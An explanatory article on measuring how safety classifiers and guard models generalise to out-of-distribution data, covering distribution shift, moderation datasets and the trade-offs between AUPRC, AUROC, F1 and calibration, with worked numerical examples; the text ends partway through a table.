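# In-distribution versus out-of-distribution generalisation of safety classifiers, measured with average AUPRC

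## Safety classifiers and what counts as in or out of distribution

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to be harmful under a policy. The policy is a written definition of harm, with its categories, that people or other models follow when they label content. Social platforms run safety classifiers on posts and comments. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, often using a guard model, which is a safety classifier built from a language model to check another model's inputs or outputs.

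Safety classifiers usually do better on test data from the same source as their training data (in-distribution, or ID) than on data from elsewhere (out-of-distribution, or OOD). Researchers often report the difference as a drop in average AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over several test datasets. AUPRC rises as the classifier ranks harmful items higher relative to harmless ones. The drop is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. The classifier may be worse at telling harmful content from harmless on unfamiliar data, but the OOD test set may also contain a smaller share of harmful items, define harm differently or consist of harder cases. Sometimes the ID score was too high because test items had leaked into the training data.

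### Scores, thresholds and errors

A safety classifier takes in a prompt (a user's message to a chatbot), a response (the chatbot's reply) or a post. Prompts and responses need separate verdicts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe but the response is not. The reverse is also common, as when a chatbot politely refuses a harmful request.

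A language model produces a score in a roundabout way. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers give a guard model the policy, the conversation and an instruction to assess it, and train it to answer with "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token. The probability of "unsafe" then serves as the score. If z_u and z_s are the model's raw outputs for the two words, and one ignores all other tokens, the score is

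s = exp(z_u) / (exp(z_u) + exp(z_s)),

which grows with the difference between z_u and z_s. Older moderation services output one score per category of harm, and Inan and colleagues took the highest of these as the overall score. A few systems expose no usable probability. GPT-4, as they prompted it, returned only a verdict, so they could report its precision and recall but no AUPRC.

To act on a score, an operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, with these results:

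| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 80/125, or 64%. Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, is 80/100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items that it flags, is 45/900, or 5%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 71%. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the FPR but cannot lower either, and it does not change how the items rank by score.

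A classifier can fail at its threshold and still rank fairly well. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments, on prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, it caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts. From a trial on 720 prompts, the researchers estimated that a threshold of about 0.037 would miss only one toxic prompt in 48. About 60% of the prompts in the main collection scored below that threshold, and the researchers treated these as harmless without human labelling. The ranking was far from perfect, but it contained a good deal of information that was lost at the recommended threshold.

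### How a distribution can change

For a safety classifier, a distribution is a joint probability p(x, y) over content x and label y, where y = 1 means harmful and y = 0 means harmless. It can be factored as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and the standard kinds of distribution shift correspond to which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of content, p(x), while the rule that ties content to label stays the same. For example, people on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a racist premise may appear in a friendly request for a ranking. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a similar contrast in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, their paper on OpenAI's moderation system. Models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, and the researchers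 thought this was probably because the text was different. Public datasets are mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's prompts were much longer and contained worked examples for the language model to imitate.

Label shift is a change in the base rate, p(y), while the distribution of items within each class stays the same. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. If the classifier from the table above, with 80% recall and a 5% FPR, ran on a million prompts of which 400 involved self-harm, it would catch 320 of them and also flag 49,980 harmless prompts. Its precision would fall from 64% to 0.6%, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

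A pure label shift leaves the best possible ranking intact. By Bayes' rule, if π is the base rate, the odds that an item is harmful are

p(y=1 | x) / p(y=0 | x) = [p(x | y=1) / p(x | y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

A new base rate multiplies every item's odds by the same constant, so the items stay in the same order. AUPRC still changes because precision depends on the base rate.

False positive rate (FPR) and precision are easy to confuse. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that they once ran a toxicity model on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because of "high false positive rates (i.e., low precision)". When harm is rare, a classifier can have low precision even if its FPR is also low. They give no numbers, so we can't tell whether the model did badly on the forum's comments or the forum simply had few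 toxic ones.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), where the same text gets a different label because the definition of harm is different. Under Meta's guidelines for Llama Guard, when someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as inappropriate, even an entirely supportive one. The OpenAI policy that Markov and colleagues describe covers graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for self-harm, so a kind reply without a link is harmless under that policy. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) distinguish "toxic" web pages that promote harm from "topical" pages that discuss it, such as a medical article on suicide prevention. They found 2.1–4.1% toxic and 3.4–10.6% topical content in large web collections. A policy that counted both as harmful could at least double the base rate.

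When a safety policy changes, a classifier that applied the old policy perfectly would still score lower under the new one, and it would be odd to call that a failure to generalise. This is less clear for guard models that read the policy as part of their input. An operator can replace the list of categories in Llama Guard's instruction, so the model receives the new definitions as input text, which it may or may not follow well.

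### The recurring datasets

Six public datasets come up often in this literature, including the four described here. Markov and colleagues released the OpenAI Moderation set, a sample, with their paper, and Lin and colleagues compiled ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot prompts. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced WildGuardMix in *WildGuard* and used it to train an open guard model, also called WildGuard. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 comes from *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025).

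The other two began as tests of chatbots. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) checks whether models refuse harmless requests, using prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It pairs these with unsafe prompts that differ by as few words as possible. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compares how well automated attacks on language models work and how well the models refuse harmful requests. Researchers have since used both to test classifiers.

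| Dataset | Source | Size | Share harmful | Who or what sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Web text from Common Crawl and model-written text | 1,680 | 31% (522 items) | OpenAI's policy, eight categories |
| ToxicChat | Real first messages to the Vicuna chatbot, spring 2023 | 10,166 | About 7%; 12.7% in the human-labelled test part | Researchers' agreement on "toxic", after definitions from work on offensive language |
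| WildGuardMix | Mostly synthetic prompts, plain and jailbreak, with some real and hand-written ones | 86,759 training items; 1,725 prompt-response pairs for testing | In the test part, about 45% of prompts and 17% of responses | Mainly GPT-4 for training; majority of three people for testing |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts from four public collections, most responses by Mistral-7B | 34,248, of which 1,984 for testing | Depends on the handling of "Needs Caution" | Majority of at least three people per conversation; three language models vote on responses in unsafe ones |
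| XSTest | Hand-written questions | 450 | 44% (200 items) | Its makers wrote each prompt to be safe or unsafe |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for attacking chatbots | 239 prompts, as Rao and colleagues use it | 100% | Its makers chose only harmful requests |

In their paper, Lin and colleagues report that 7.10% of the full ToxicChat dataset is toxic, while their post announcing the data gives 7.18%. But they evaluated models only on items that people had labelled, which excludes the prompts that Perspective API had already cleared. In the version that Rao and colleagues used, 362 of 2,853 prompts (12.7%) are toxic, and many of the easiest harmless prompts are gone. Two results reported on ToxicChat may therefore rest on base rates that differ by a factor of almost two.

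In Aegis 2.0, annotators could mark an unclear item "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues counted these items as safe in all their experiments, but note that a developer who wants a stricter model can count them as unsafe. Relabelling them this way is pure concept shift, because the labels change while the text stays the same.

Rao and colleagues also made an offshoot of XSTest with 446 model responses. Their text gives 368 as harmful and 78 as benign, but their benchmark table reverses the two numbers. The table is more plausible, since most XSTest prompts are safe, and it puts the base rate of harmful responses at 17% rather than the 83% implied by the text.

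HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so a classifier cannot produce false positives on it. Precision is therefore 100% at every threshold, and any classifier, even one that scores at random, gets an AUPRC of 1. F1 on such a set depends only on recall. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 9.6% for OpenAI's moderation service on these prompts, which corresponds to a recall of about 5%.

### Held-out splits, outside datasets and degrees of "unseen"

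The usual ID test set is a random part of the training source that the developers hold back. Inan and colleagues held back a quarter of their 13,997 labelled examples, and Lin and colleagues held back half of ToxicChat. The training and test parts then follow the same p(x, y), apart from chance differences, and share any quirks of the source. The match is less exact in WildGuardMix. Its test items come from the same synthetic pipeline as most of its training items, but people labelled the test items and GPT-4 labelled most of the training items. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of prompts and 82% of responses. Even an ID score can therefore reflect some disagreement about what counts as harm.

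The usual OOD test set is a whole dataset that someone else made. Some experimenters use a leave-one-dataset-out design, in which they train on all their datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat for each. Switching datasets tends to change the source of the prompts, the share that are harmful, and the definition of harm all at once. Going from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat replaces mostly synthetic prompts with real ones and cuts the harmful share from about 45% to 7% or 13%. It also replaces a policy covering 13 kinds of risk, including copyright violations and misinformation, with a much narrower definition of toxicity.

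Keeping the test set fixed while changing the training data rules out the test set's base rate and difficulty as explanations for a difference in scores. Lin and colleagues trained separate copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on ToxicChat and on each of six other datasets, then tested every copy on ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72.1%, and the best of the other six datasets gave 51.6%. Differences in how the datasets define toxicity could still explain this gap.

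Test items can be unseen to different degrees. An item may be new only in its wording, or it may bring a topic, language, policy or type of attack that the training data lacked. Ghosh and colleagues tested their model on a new policy covering requests for financial, medical and legal advice and for explicit images. These categories were absent from the training policy, and the model received them only at test time. These datasets hardly cover new languages, since more than 99% of ToxicChat is in English and Aegis 2.0 is mostly in English.

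How much the degree matters shows in an experiment by Rao and colleagues, who retrained WildGuard several times and left out one part of the training data each time. These are the resulting F1 scores, in per cent, for harmful prompts:

| Training data | ToxicChat | Aegis (first version) | Jailbreaks in WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 89.4 | 85.5 |
| Without real user prompts | 60.5 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
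| Without annotator-written prompts | 71.5 | 79.4 | 84.8 |
| Without synthetic jailbreaks | 71.1 | 90.9 | 77.1 |

Each omission lowers F1 by 8 to 10 points in one column and barely changes the other two. This is because some of the real user prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the same organisation that hosted the chatbot behind ToxicChat, and many of the annotator-written prompts came from the Anthropic collection that also supplied the Aegis test prompts. Rao and colleagues list ToxicChat and Aegis as outside benchmarks, which is fair in the sense that they did not train on the test items. But ten points on ToxicChat depended on the real user prompts, which made up only 1,888 of the 86,759 training items, about 2%. Since F1 describes a single threshold, the table doesn't show how much of each loss comes from worse ranking and how much from scores shifting up or down as a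 whole.

A dataset is out of distribution only relative to a particular model. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless training prompts based on the ten prompt types in XSTest, so Ghosh and colleagues mark XSTest as in-domain for WildGuard. In the same comparison, they mark the OpenAI Moderation set as in-domain for OpenAI's own service. Averaging across such a table combines in-distribution results for one model with out-of-distribution results for another.

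"Zero-shot" means that the model received no worked examples of the task in its instruction. Inan and colleagues use the term for runs in which Llama Guard did receive the benchmark's own list of categories. A zero-shot result on a public benchmark is out of distribution (OOD) only if the benchmark was not in the training data, and outsiders often cannot check this. Ghosh and colleagues note that Meta and Google have not released the data they used to train the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models, respectively. Part of the OpenAI Moderation set comes from Common Crawl, which is also a standard source of training data for language models. Some guard models may therefore have trained on text from that benchmark, though without its labels, before any safety training.

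### Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different task

The term "out-of-distribution" is also used in OOD detection, a neighbouring field that aims to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed standard tasks and metrics for it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their baseline takes the probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer and treats a low value as a sign that the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, this method separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%, meaning that a random film review got a higher top probability than a random product review 95% of the time.

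Generalisation concerns whether the classifier judged the sentiment of the product reviews correctly, which is separate from detecting that the reviews are unfamiliar. A safety classifier may score a prompt in unfamiliar slang correctly without flagging the slang as new. A detector may also flag unfamiliar text perfectly while the harm scores on that text are useless.

Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and research on moderation both report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), but they use different positive classes. The positive class is "harmful" in moderation research, and "familiar" or "unfamiliar" in Hendrycks and Gimpel's work on detection. With product reviews as the positive class, their method reached an AUPRC of 60%, against 11% for random guessing. An "OOD AUPRC" from a detection paper measures how well a method separates unfamiliar items from familiar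 ones, so it is not meaningfully comparable with a guard model's AUPRC on an outside dataset.

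## How the area under the precision-recall curve is computed and why moderation uses it

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, with recall on the horizontal axis. The area under it, AUPRC, is 1 for a classifier that scores every harmful item above every harmless one. For a classifier that scores at random, it is about equal to the share of harmful items in the dataset (the base rate), because a random selection of items contains roughly that share.

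### Average precision by hand

To draw the curve, we sort the test items by score and lower the threshold past them one at a time. Suppose a classifier ranks ten prompts, and the three harmful ones come 1st, 3rd and 6th.

| Threshold just below rank | Label at that rank | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Harmless | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Harmful | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
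| 4 | Harmless | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 5 | Harmless | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 |
| 6 | Harmful | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 |
| 7 to 10 | Harmless | falls from 0.43 to 0.30 | 3/3 |

The usual way to get an area from these points is average precision (AP),

AP = Σ_k (R_k − R_(k−1)) P_k,

where P_k and R_k are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold and R_0 is 0. This is the formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library. Harmless prompts add nothing to the sum, because recall doesn't change when the threshold passes them. Each harmful prompt adds a third of the precision at its own rank, so AP is the mean of those three precisions:

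AP = (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. It is easier to compute as the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. Three harmful and seven harmless prompts make 21 pairs. The harmful prompt at rank 1 outscores all seven harmless ones, the one at rank 3 outscores six, and the one at rank 6 outscores four, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 and, on a large dataset with the same base rate, an AUPRC of about 0.3, so the two numbers are not on the same scale.

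Ranking items by likelihood ratio, p(x | y=1) / p(x | y=0), maximises both AUPRC and AUROC. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that this order gives the highest possible AUPRC. At any given recall, flagging the items with the highest likelihood ratios produces the fewest false positives and therefore the highest precision. Because this is true at every level of recall, the area under the curve is also as large as possible. The same argument works for AUROC, so the two measures can disagree only about classifiers whose rankings are not optimal.

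### Straight lines, ties and yes/no verdicts

Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps. Some software joins the points with straight lines instead, which can greatly overestimate the area when the points are far apart. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold the classifier flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, for a precision of 0.50, and at a lower one it flags 10 positives and 30 negatives, for a precision of 0.25. If the extra items arrive at an even rate between the two thresholds, each new positive comes with five new negatives. Precision after the first new positive is then 6/16, or 0.375, while a straight line gives 0.45.

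Linear interpolation can greatly overstate the area. In another of their examples, a dataset has 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the only known point on the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines from that point to the ends of the graph give an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031.

This has little effect when all ten scores are distinct. Straight lines give the example classifier 0.68, slightly less than its AP of 0.72. But suppose the classifier gave the prompts at ranks 2 to 6 the same score. A threshold can't separate tied prompts, so the curve would go straight from the point after rank 1 to the point after rank 6. AP would be (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 3/6) = 0.67. Straight lines would give 0.83, so the classifier would score higher by that method because it had stopped distinguishing between five of its prompts.

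A classifier that answers only yes or no is the extreme case, since every item is tied with all the others that got the same answer. If its recall is R, its precision is P and the base rate is π, the formula reduces to

AP = R × P + (1 − R) × π.

The classifier from the earlier table of 1,000 prompts had a recall of 80% and a precision of 64% at a base rate of 10%. If we had only its yes-or-no verdicts, without scores, its AP would be 0.53. Joining the points of its precision-recall curve with straight lines would give an area of 0.73.

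Differences this large occur in practice. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular tools on one yes/no classifier of blood cells and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. The choice of tool also changed which classifier came out ahead. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, the same team ranked first of 13 by some calculations and last by others. Most of the tools agreed exactly on AUROC. scikit-learn can produce both kinds of AUPRC, depending on which function is called, and average_precision_score joined points with straight lines before version 0.19. If a paper reports "AUPRC" without naming the method, readers therefore can't be sure how the number was calculated.

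Moderation systems often return coarse scores or none. *RigorLLM* (2024) reports no AUPRC for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails because that system returned only yes or no. Inan and colleagues left Microsoft's Azure content safety service out of their AUPRC results because it returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, not a probability. That seems too strict, since AUPRC only requires that examples can be ranked, and seven levels are enough for a rough ranking if the calculation handles ties properly.

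### Why rare harm led to AUPRC

When almost everything is harmless, a measure that gives credit for correctly leaving harmless items alone can be high even if the classifier catches nothing harmful. Markov and colleagues found that 96.57% of a random sample of their traffic was safe, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been about 97% accurate. They ran into the same problem when auditing their human annotators, who agreed with the auditors on nearly everything because nearly everything was harmless. They switched to computing F1 on samples chosen to contain likely harm.

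The false-positive rate (FPR) has a milder version of the same problem. Precision can fall sharply while the FPR stays the same, as with the self-harm prompts earlier. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier that finds 500 of 1,000 positives at an FPR of 16%. Its precision is about 75% with 1,000 negatives and about 25% with 10,000. The point on the ROC curve and the AUROC are the same in both cases, but the AUPRC is lower with 10,000 negatives.

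They also found this on real data when they ran five tools for finding microRNA genes on a worm genome dataset with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The tool with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Most of what it ranked highly was not a microRNA gene, even though its AUROC was far above chance. Another tool had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of only 0.772.

Precision and recall do not use true negatives. Adding a million obviously harmless prompts to a test set would not change AUPRC if they all scored below the lowest-scoring harmful prompt. AUROC would rise towards 1, because each new prompt would add pairs that the classifier orders correctly. A developer can therefore raise AUROC by padding a test set with easy harmless items, without improving the classifier.

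Markov and colleagues helped to make AUPRC a standard measure in moderation. They reported it for each of their eight categories of harm and used it to compare their model with Perspective API. On hateful content in their public test set, for example, their model scored 0.797 and Perspective 0.691. Inan and colleagues adopted AUPRC from them the following year for Llama Guard, explaining that it highlights performance on the "unsafe" class and helps in choosing a threshold. Only the curve helps with the threshold, however, because it shows the precision at each level of recall, which the area reduces to a single number. *RigorLLM* also reports AUPRC for the OpenAI Moderation set and ToxicChat.

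AUPRC depends on the base rate, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, notes that a perfect ranking still has an average precision of 1 at any base rate. The base rate changes how much each error lowers the score. The study uses average precision to select models but also reports AUROC, which summarises the ranking without depending on the base rate.

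### The case against AUPRC

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. Their Theorem 1 puts the two into matching forms. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen harmful item, π the base rate, and q(t) the share of all items that score t or higher. Then

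AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / q(t)],

where E is the average over the harmful items. In the ten-prompt example, the FPRs at the three harmful prompts are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, and one minus their mean is 17/21, the AUROC. The shares flagged at those points are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing each FPR by its share, averaging, multiplying by 0.7 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.72, the AP.

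Apart from the base rate, which is the same for every classifier on a given dataset, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in the division by q(t). Near the top of the list q(t) is small, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC a lot, while one further down lowers it less. AUROC weights false positives equally wherever they appear in the list.

Theorem 2 concerns the smallest possible repair to a ranking. Call it a mistake when a harmless item sits directly above a harmful one, and repair it by swapping the two. According to the theorem, every such repair raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more for repairs higher up the list. The example ranking has two harmful prompts that could move up a place:

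| Ranks of the harmful prompts | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 (original) | 0.72 | 17/21 = 0.81 |
| 1, 2, 6 (rank 3 moves to 2) | 0.83 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| 1, 3, 5 (rank 6 moves to 5) | 0.76 | 18/21 = 0.86 |

Either swap puts one more of the 21 pairs in the right order, but the swap near the top raises AP more than three times as much as the other.

The theorem's claim about AUPRC usually holds, but it has exceptions. When the k-th harmful item moves from rank r to rank r − 1, the precision at that item rises from k/r to k/(r − 1), so AP rises by k / (r(r − 1)) divided by the number of harmful items. This gain shrinks quickly as r grows, but it also increases with k, which is larger for harmful items further down the list. If the top of the list is mostly harmless, a swap lower down can therefore raise AP more than one higher up. For example, with eight prompts and harmful ones at ranks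 5, 6 and 8, moving the last harmful prompt up one rank gives an AP of 0.321, while moving the first up one rank gives 0.319. The published proof misses this because it doesn't account for the swap also reducing the number of flagged items by one. The exception will rarely matter for any classifier good enough to use.

AUROC and AUPRC can disagree about which of two classifiers is better. Davis and Goadrich proved that one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is also nowhere below the other's. In that case, both areas favour the same classifier, but they may disagree when the curves cross. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514 because it ranked over half of the positives very high. The other had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

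The value of the extra weight at the top depends on what happens to the flagged items. If the ten prompts go to a reviewer who has time to read only two, the reviewer sees one harmful prompt in the original ranking. Moving the harmful prompt at rank 3 up to rank 2 means the reviewer sees two, while the swap lower down doesn't change what the reviewer sees. AUPRC's extra weight at the top is therefore appropriate here, as it would be for a platform whose moderators can read only a small part of what users report.

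Suppose an operator has to catch all three harmful prompts, because missing one could get someone killed. The threshold must go below rank 6, which produces three false alarms. The swap near the top doesn't change that number, while moving the last harmful prompt up to rank 5 reduces it to two, yet AUPRC gives less credit for the second change. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missing a case has serious consequences, or when nobody knows yet how people will use a model. Most published comparisons of guard models meet the second condition.

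AUROC is also not ideal when missing harmful content is the more serious error. It weights all mistakes equally, but the operator cares most about the harmful items with the lowest scores. It also covers false-positive rates that no chatbot company would accept. If a company will block at most 5% of harmless prompts, 95% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis is irrelevant to it, and recall at a 5% false-positive rate would be a more direct measure than AUROC or AUPRC.

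### Groups with different base rates

Theorem 3 extends the argument to test sets that mix groups of items. For example, a test set might combine posts from a forum full of abuse with posts from a gardening forum that has almost none. If the scores on the gardening posts are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 are harmful and likewise for other scores, very few of these posts can have high scores. At a base rate of 0.1%, at most 0.2% of them can score above 0.5, because more than half of the posts above that score must be harmful. The gardening posts therefore sit low in the combined ranking, where repairs add little to AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues prove that as one group's base rate goes to zero, the probability that the most valuable repair lies entirely within the other group goes to one.

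They tested how this affects model selection in a simulation with two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best version. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four standard fairness-research datasets, including records of reoffending and bar exam results, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and AUPRC favoured the group with more positives where the base rates were further apart.

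None of those datasets involved moderation, but moderation data often meets the same conditions, since harm is more frequent in some communities, languages and products than in others. A developer who picks a model by its AUPRC on pooled data could therefore choose one that works less well where harm is rare. Computing AUPRC on each dataset separately and then averaging removes this trade-off between datasets, but not between groups within a dataset.

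McDermott and colleagues also investigated the origin of the belief that AUPRC is superior. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most cited source, with 144 citations, was Davis and Goadrich, who argued that precision-recall curves are more informative when positives are rare but did not claim that the area is a better basis for comparing models.

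*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reaches a similar view. It finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading under imbalance, and it warns against confusing how rare a condition is with how harmful it is to miss. These objections don't refute Saito and Rehmsmeier's point that precision measures what share of flagged items are harmful, which AUROC doesn't. But precision describes one classifier at one base rate, so a larger AUPRC doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier.

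Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, used simulations to compare how well AUROC and AUPRC distinguish between classifiers of similar quality despite sampling noise in the test set. AUROC usually did better, but AUPRC did better when the classifiers were already strong and the outcome was rare. These conditions roughly match a good guard model on live traffic, but not a weak one on a public benchmark where a third of the items are harmful. The result depends on Beam's assumption about how classifiers improve, which in the simplest version is that the scores of all positive items rise by the same amount.

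### F1, recall and GuardBench's objection

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 40 datasets for testing guard models, and its public leaderboard ranks models by F1 rather than AUPRC. The reason given on the leaderboard is that AUPRC "overemphasizes models' Precision at the expense of Recall" and so hides important details.

A second classifier might rank the three harmful prompts 1st, 2nd and 10th. Although it ranks one of them last, its AP is (1 + 1 + 3/10)/3 = 0.77, higher than the 0.72 of the first classifier, which ranks all three in the top six. AUROC reverses the order, with 0.67 for the second classifier and 0.81 for the first.

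F1 doesn't reliably fix the problem, because it depends on the threshold. If both classifiers flag their top six prompts, the first has an F1 of 0.67 and the second 0.44. If both flag only their top two, the first gets 0.40 and the second 0.80, although neither ranking has changed. A comparison by F1 is therefore partly a comparison of thresholds, and researchers don't always choose the same ones. *RigorLLM* uses 0.5 for both OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, whereas Lin and colleagues used a recommended value of 0.7 for Perspective on ToxicChat.

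This dependence is useful to someone who plans to use a guard model without changing its threshold, because F1 at the default threshold measures how well the model will perform, including any loss from a badly placed threshold. It is less useful to someone who will choose a threshold on their own data, because the score mixes a property of the model with a setting they are about to change.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) go further than GuardBench and treat recall as the main measure. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, they test 14 models on 79,331 items and argue that missing harmful content is a greater risk than a false alarm, so a model with high precision can still be dangerous if it flags too few items. Prioritising recall is reasonable for severe harms, but recall isn't enough on its own, because a model that flags every prompt has a recall of 100% and is unusable.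 Recall becomes informative once we also set how many false alarms are acceptable.

The field has not settled on one measure. The GuardBench software has offered AUPRC as an option since October 2025, alongside recall, false positive rate and others. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared guard models on three datasets in partnership with NVIDIA. It used average F1 as the headline number and noted that there was no common standard for evaluating such models.

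### Calibration and fixed thresholds

AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score, squaring it or rescaling it to lie between 0.98 and 0.99 does not change the area. The same is true of AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* illustrates this with a model that estimates cancer risk. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would change neither area, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

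In the ten-prompt example, suppose the top six prompts score between 0.62 and 0.96 and the others score below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 flags all three harmful prompts, with three false alarms. Halving every score lowers the highest to 0.48, so the same threshold flags nothing. Recall falls from 100% to zero, while AP stays at 0.72.

A separate measure is needed for this kind of failure. A common one is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to guard models. One sorts the model's N verdicts into M bins according to how confident the model was, and computes

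ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |Acc(B_m) − Conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of verdicts in bin m, Acc(B_m) is the share of them that are correct, and Conf(B_m) is their average confidence. If a model is 95% confident in each of 200 verdicts and 150 of them are correct, that bin has an error of 20 percentage points. An ECE of zero would mean that confidence and accuracy match in every bin. It would not mean that the model is any good at ranking, since a model that gave every prompt the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated and useless.

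Poor calibration is often easy to repair. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples from the new source can move the threshold or rescale the scores, whereas fixing a poor ranking usually requires a better model. It is therefore useful to measure ranking separately from calibration, as AUPRC does. Perspective API's very low recall on ToxicChat was partly a calibration problem that could be repaired in this way.

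A classifier can have a high AUPRC on each of two datasets and still work badly when an operator has to use one threshold for both. Suppose it scores harmless prompts at 0.1 and harmful ones at 0.3 on familiar data, but at 0.5 and 0.9 on unfamiliar data. The ranking within each dataset is perfect, so AUPRC is 1 on both and the generalisation gap is zero. But a threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompts in the familiar data would flag every harmless prompt in the unfamiliar data.

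## How base rates and averaging affect the gap

The generalisation gap in average AUPRC is a classifier's score on its ID test set minus its mean score on the OOD datasets:

gap = AUPRC_ID − (AUPRC_1 + … + AUPRC_K) / K,

where K is the number of OOD datasets. Since AUPRC depends on the base rate, a classifier can have a large gap even if it separates harmful from harmless content equally well everywhere.

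### One classifier at three base rates

Let π be the base rate and TPR (the true-positive rate) another name for recall. At a given threshold, flagged harmful items make up π × TPR of the whole test set and flagged harmless items (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested this formula on simulated data. He measured a classifier's curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict its curve on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the curve he then measured. Under the formula, a random classifier has an AUPRC of about π because its TPR equals its FPR.

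The table describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts prompts into four levels of risk. It shows the classifier's recall and FPR when it flags the top level, the top two or the top three, and the resulting precision at three base rates.

| Flagged levels | Recall | FPR | Precision, 48% harmful | Precision, 31% harmful | Precision, 7% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 50% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
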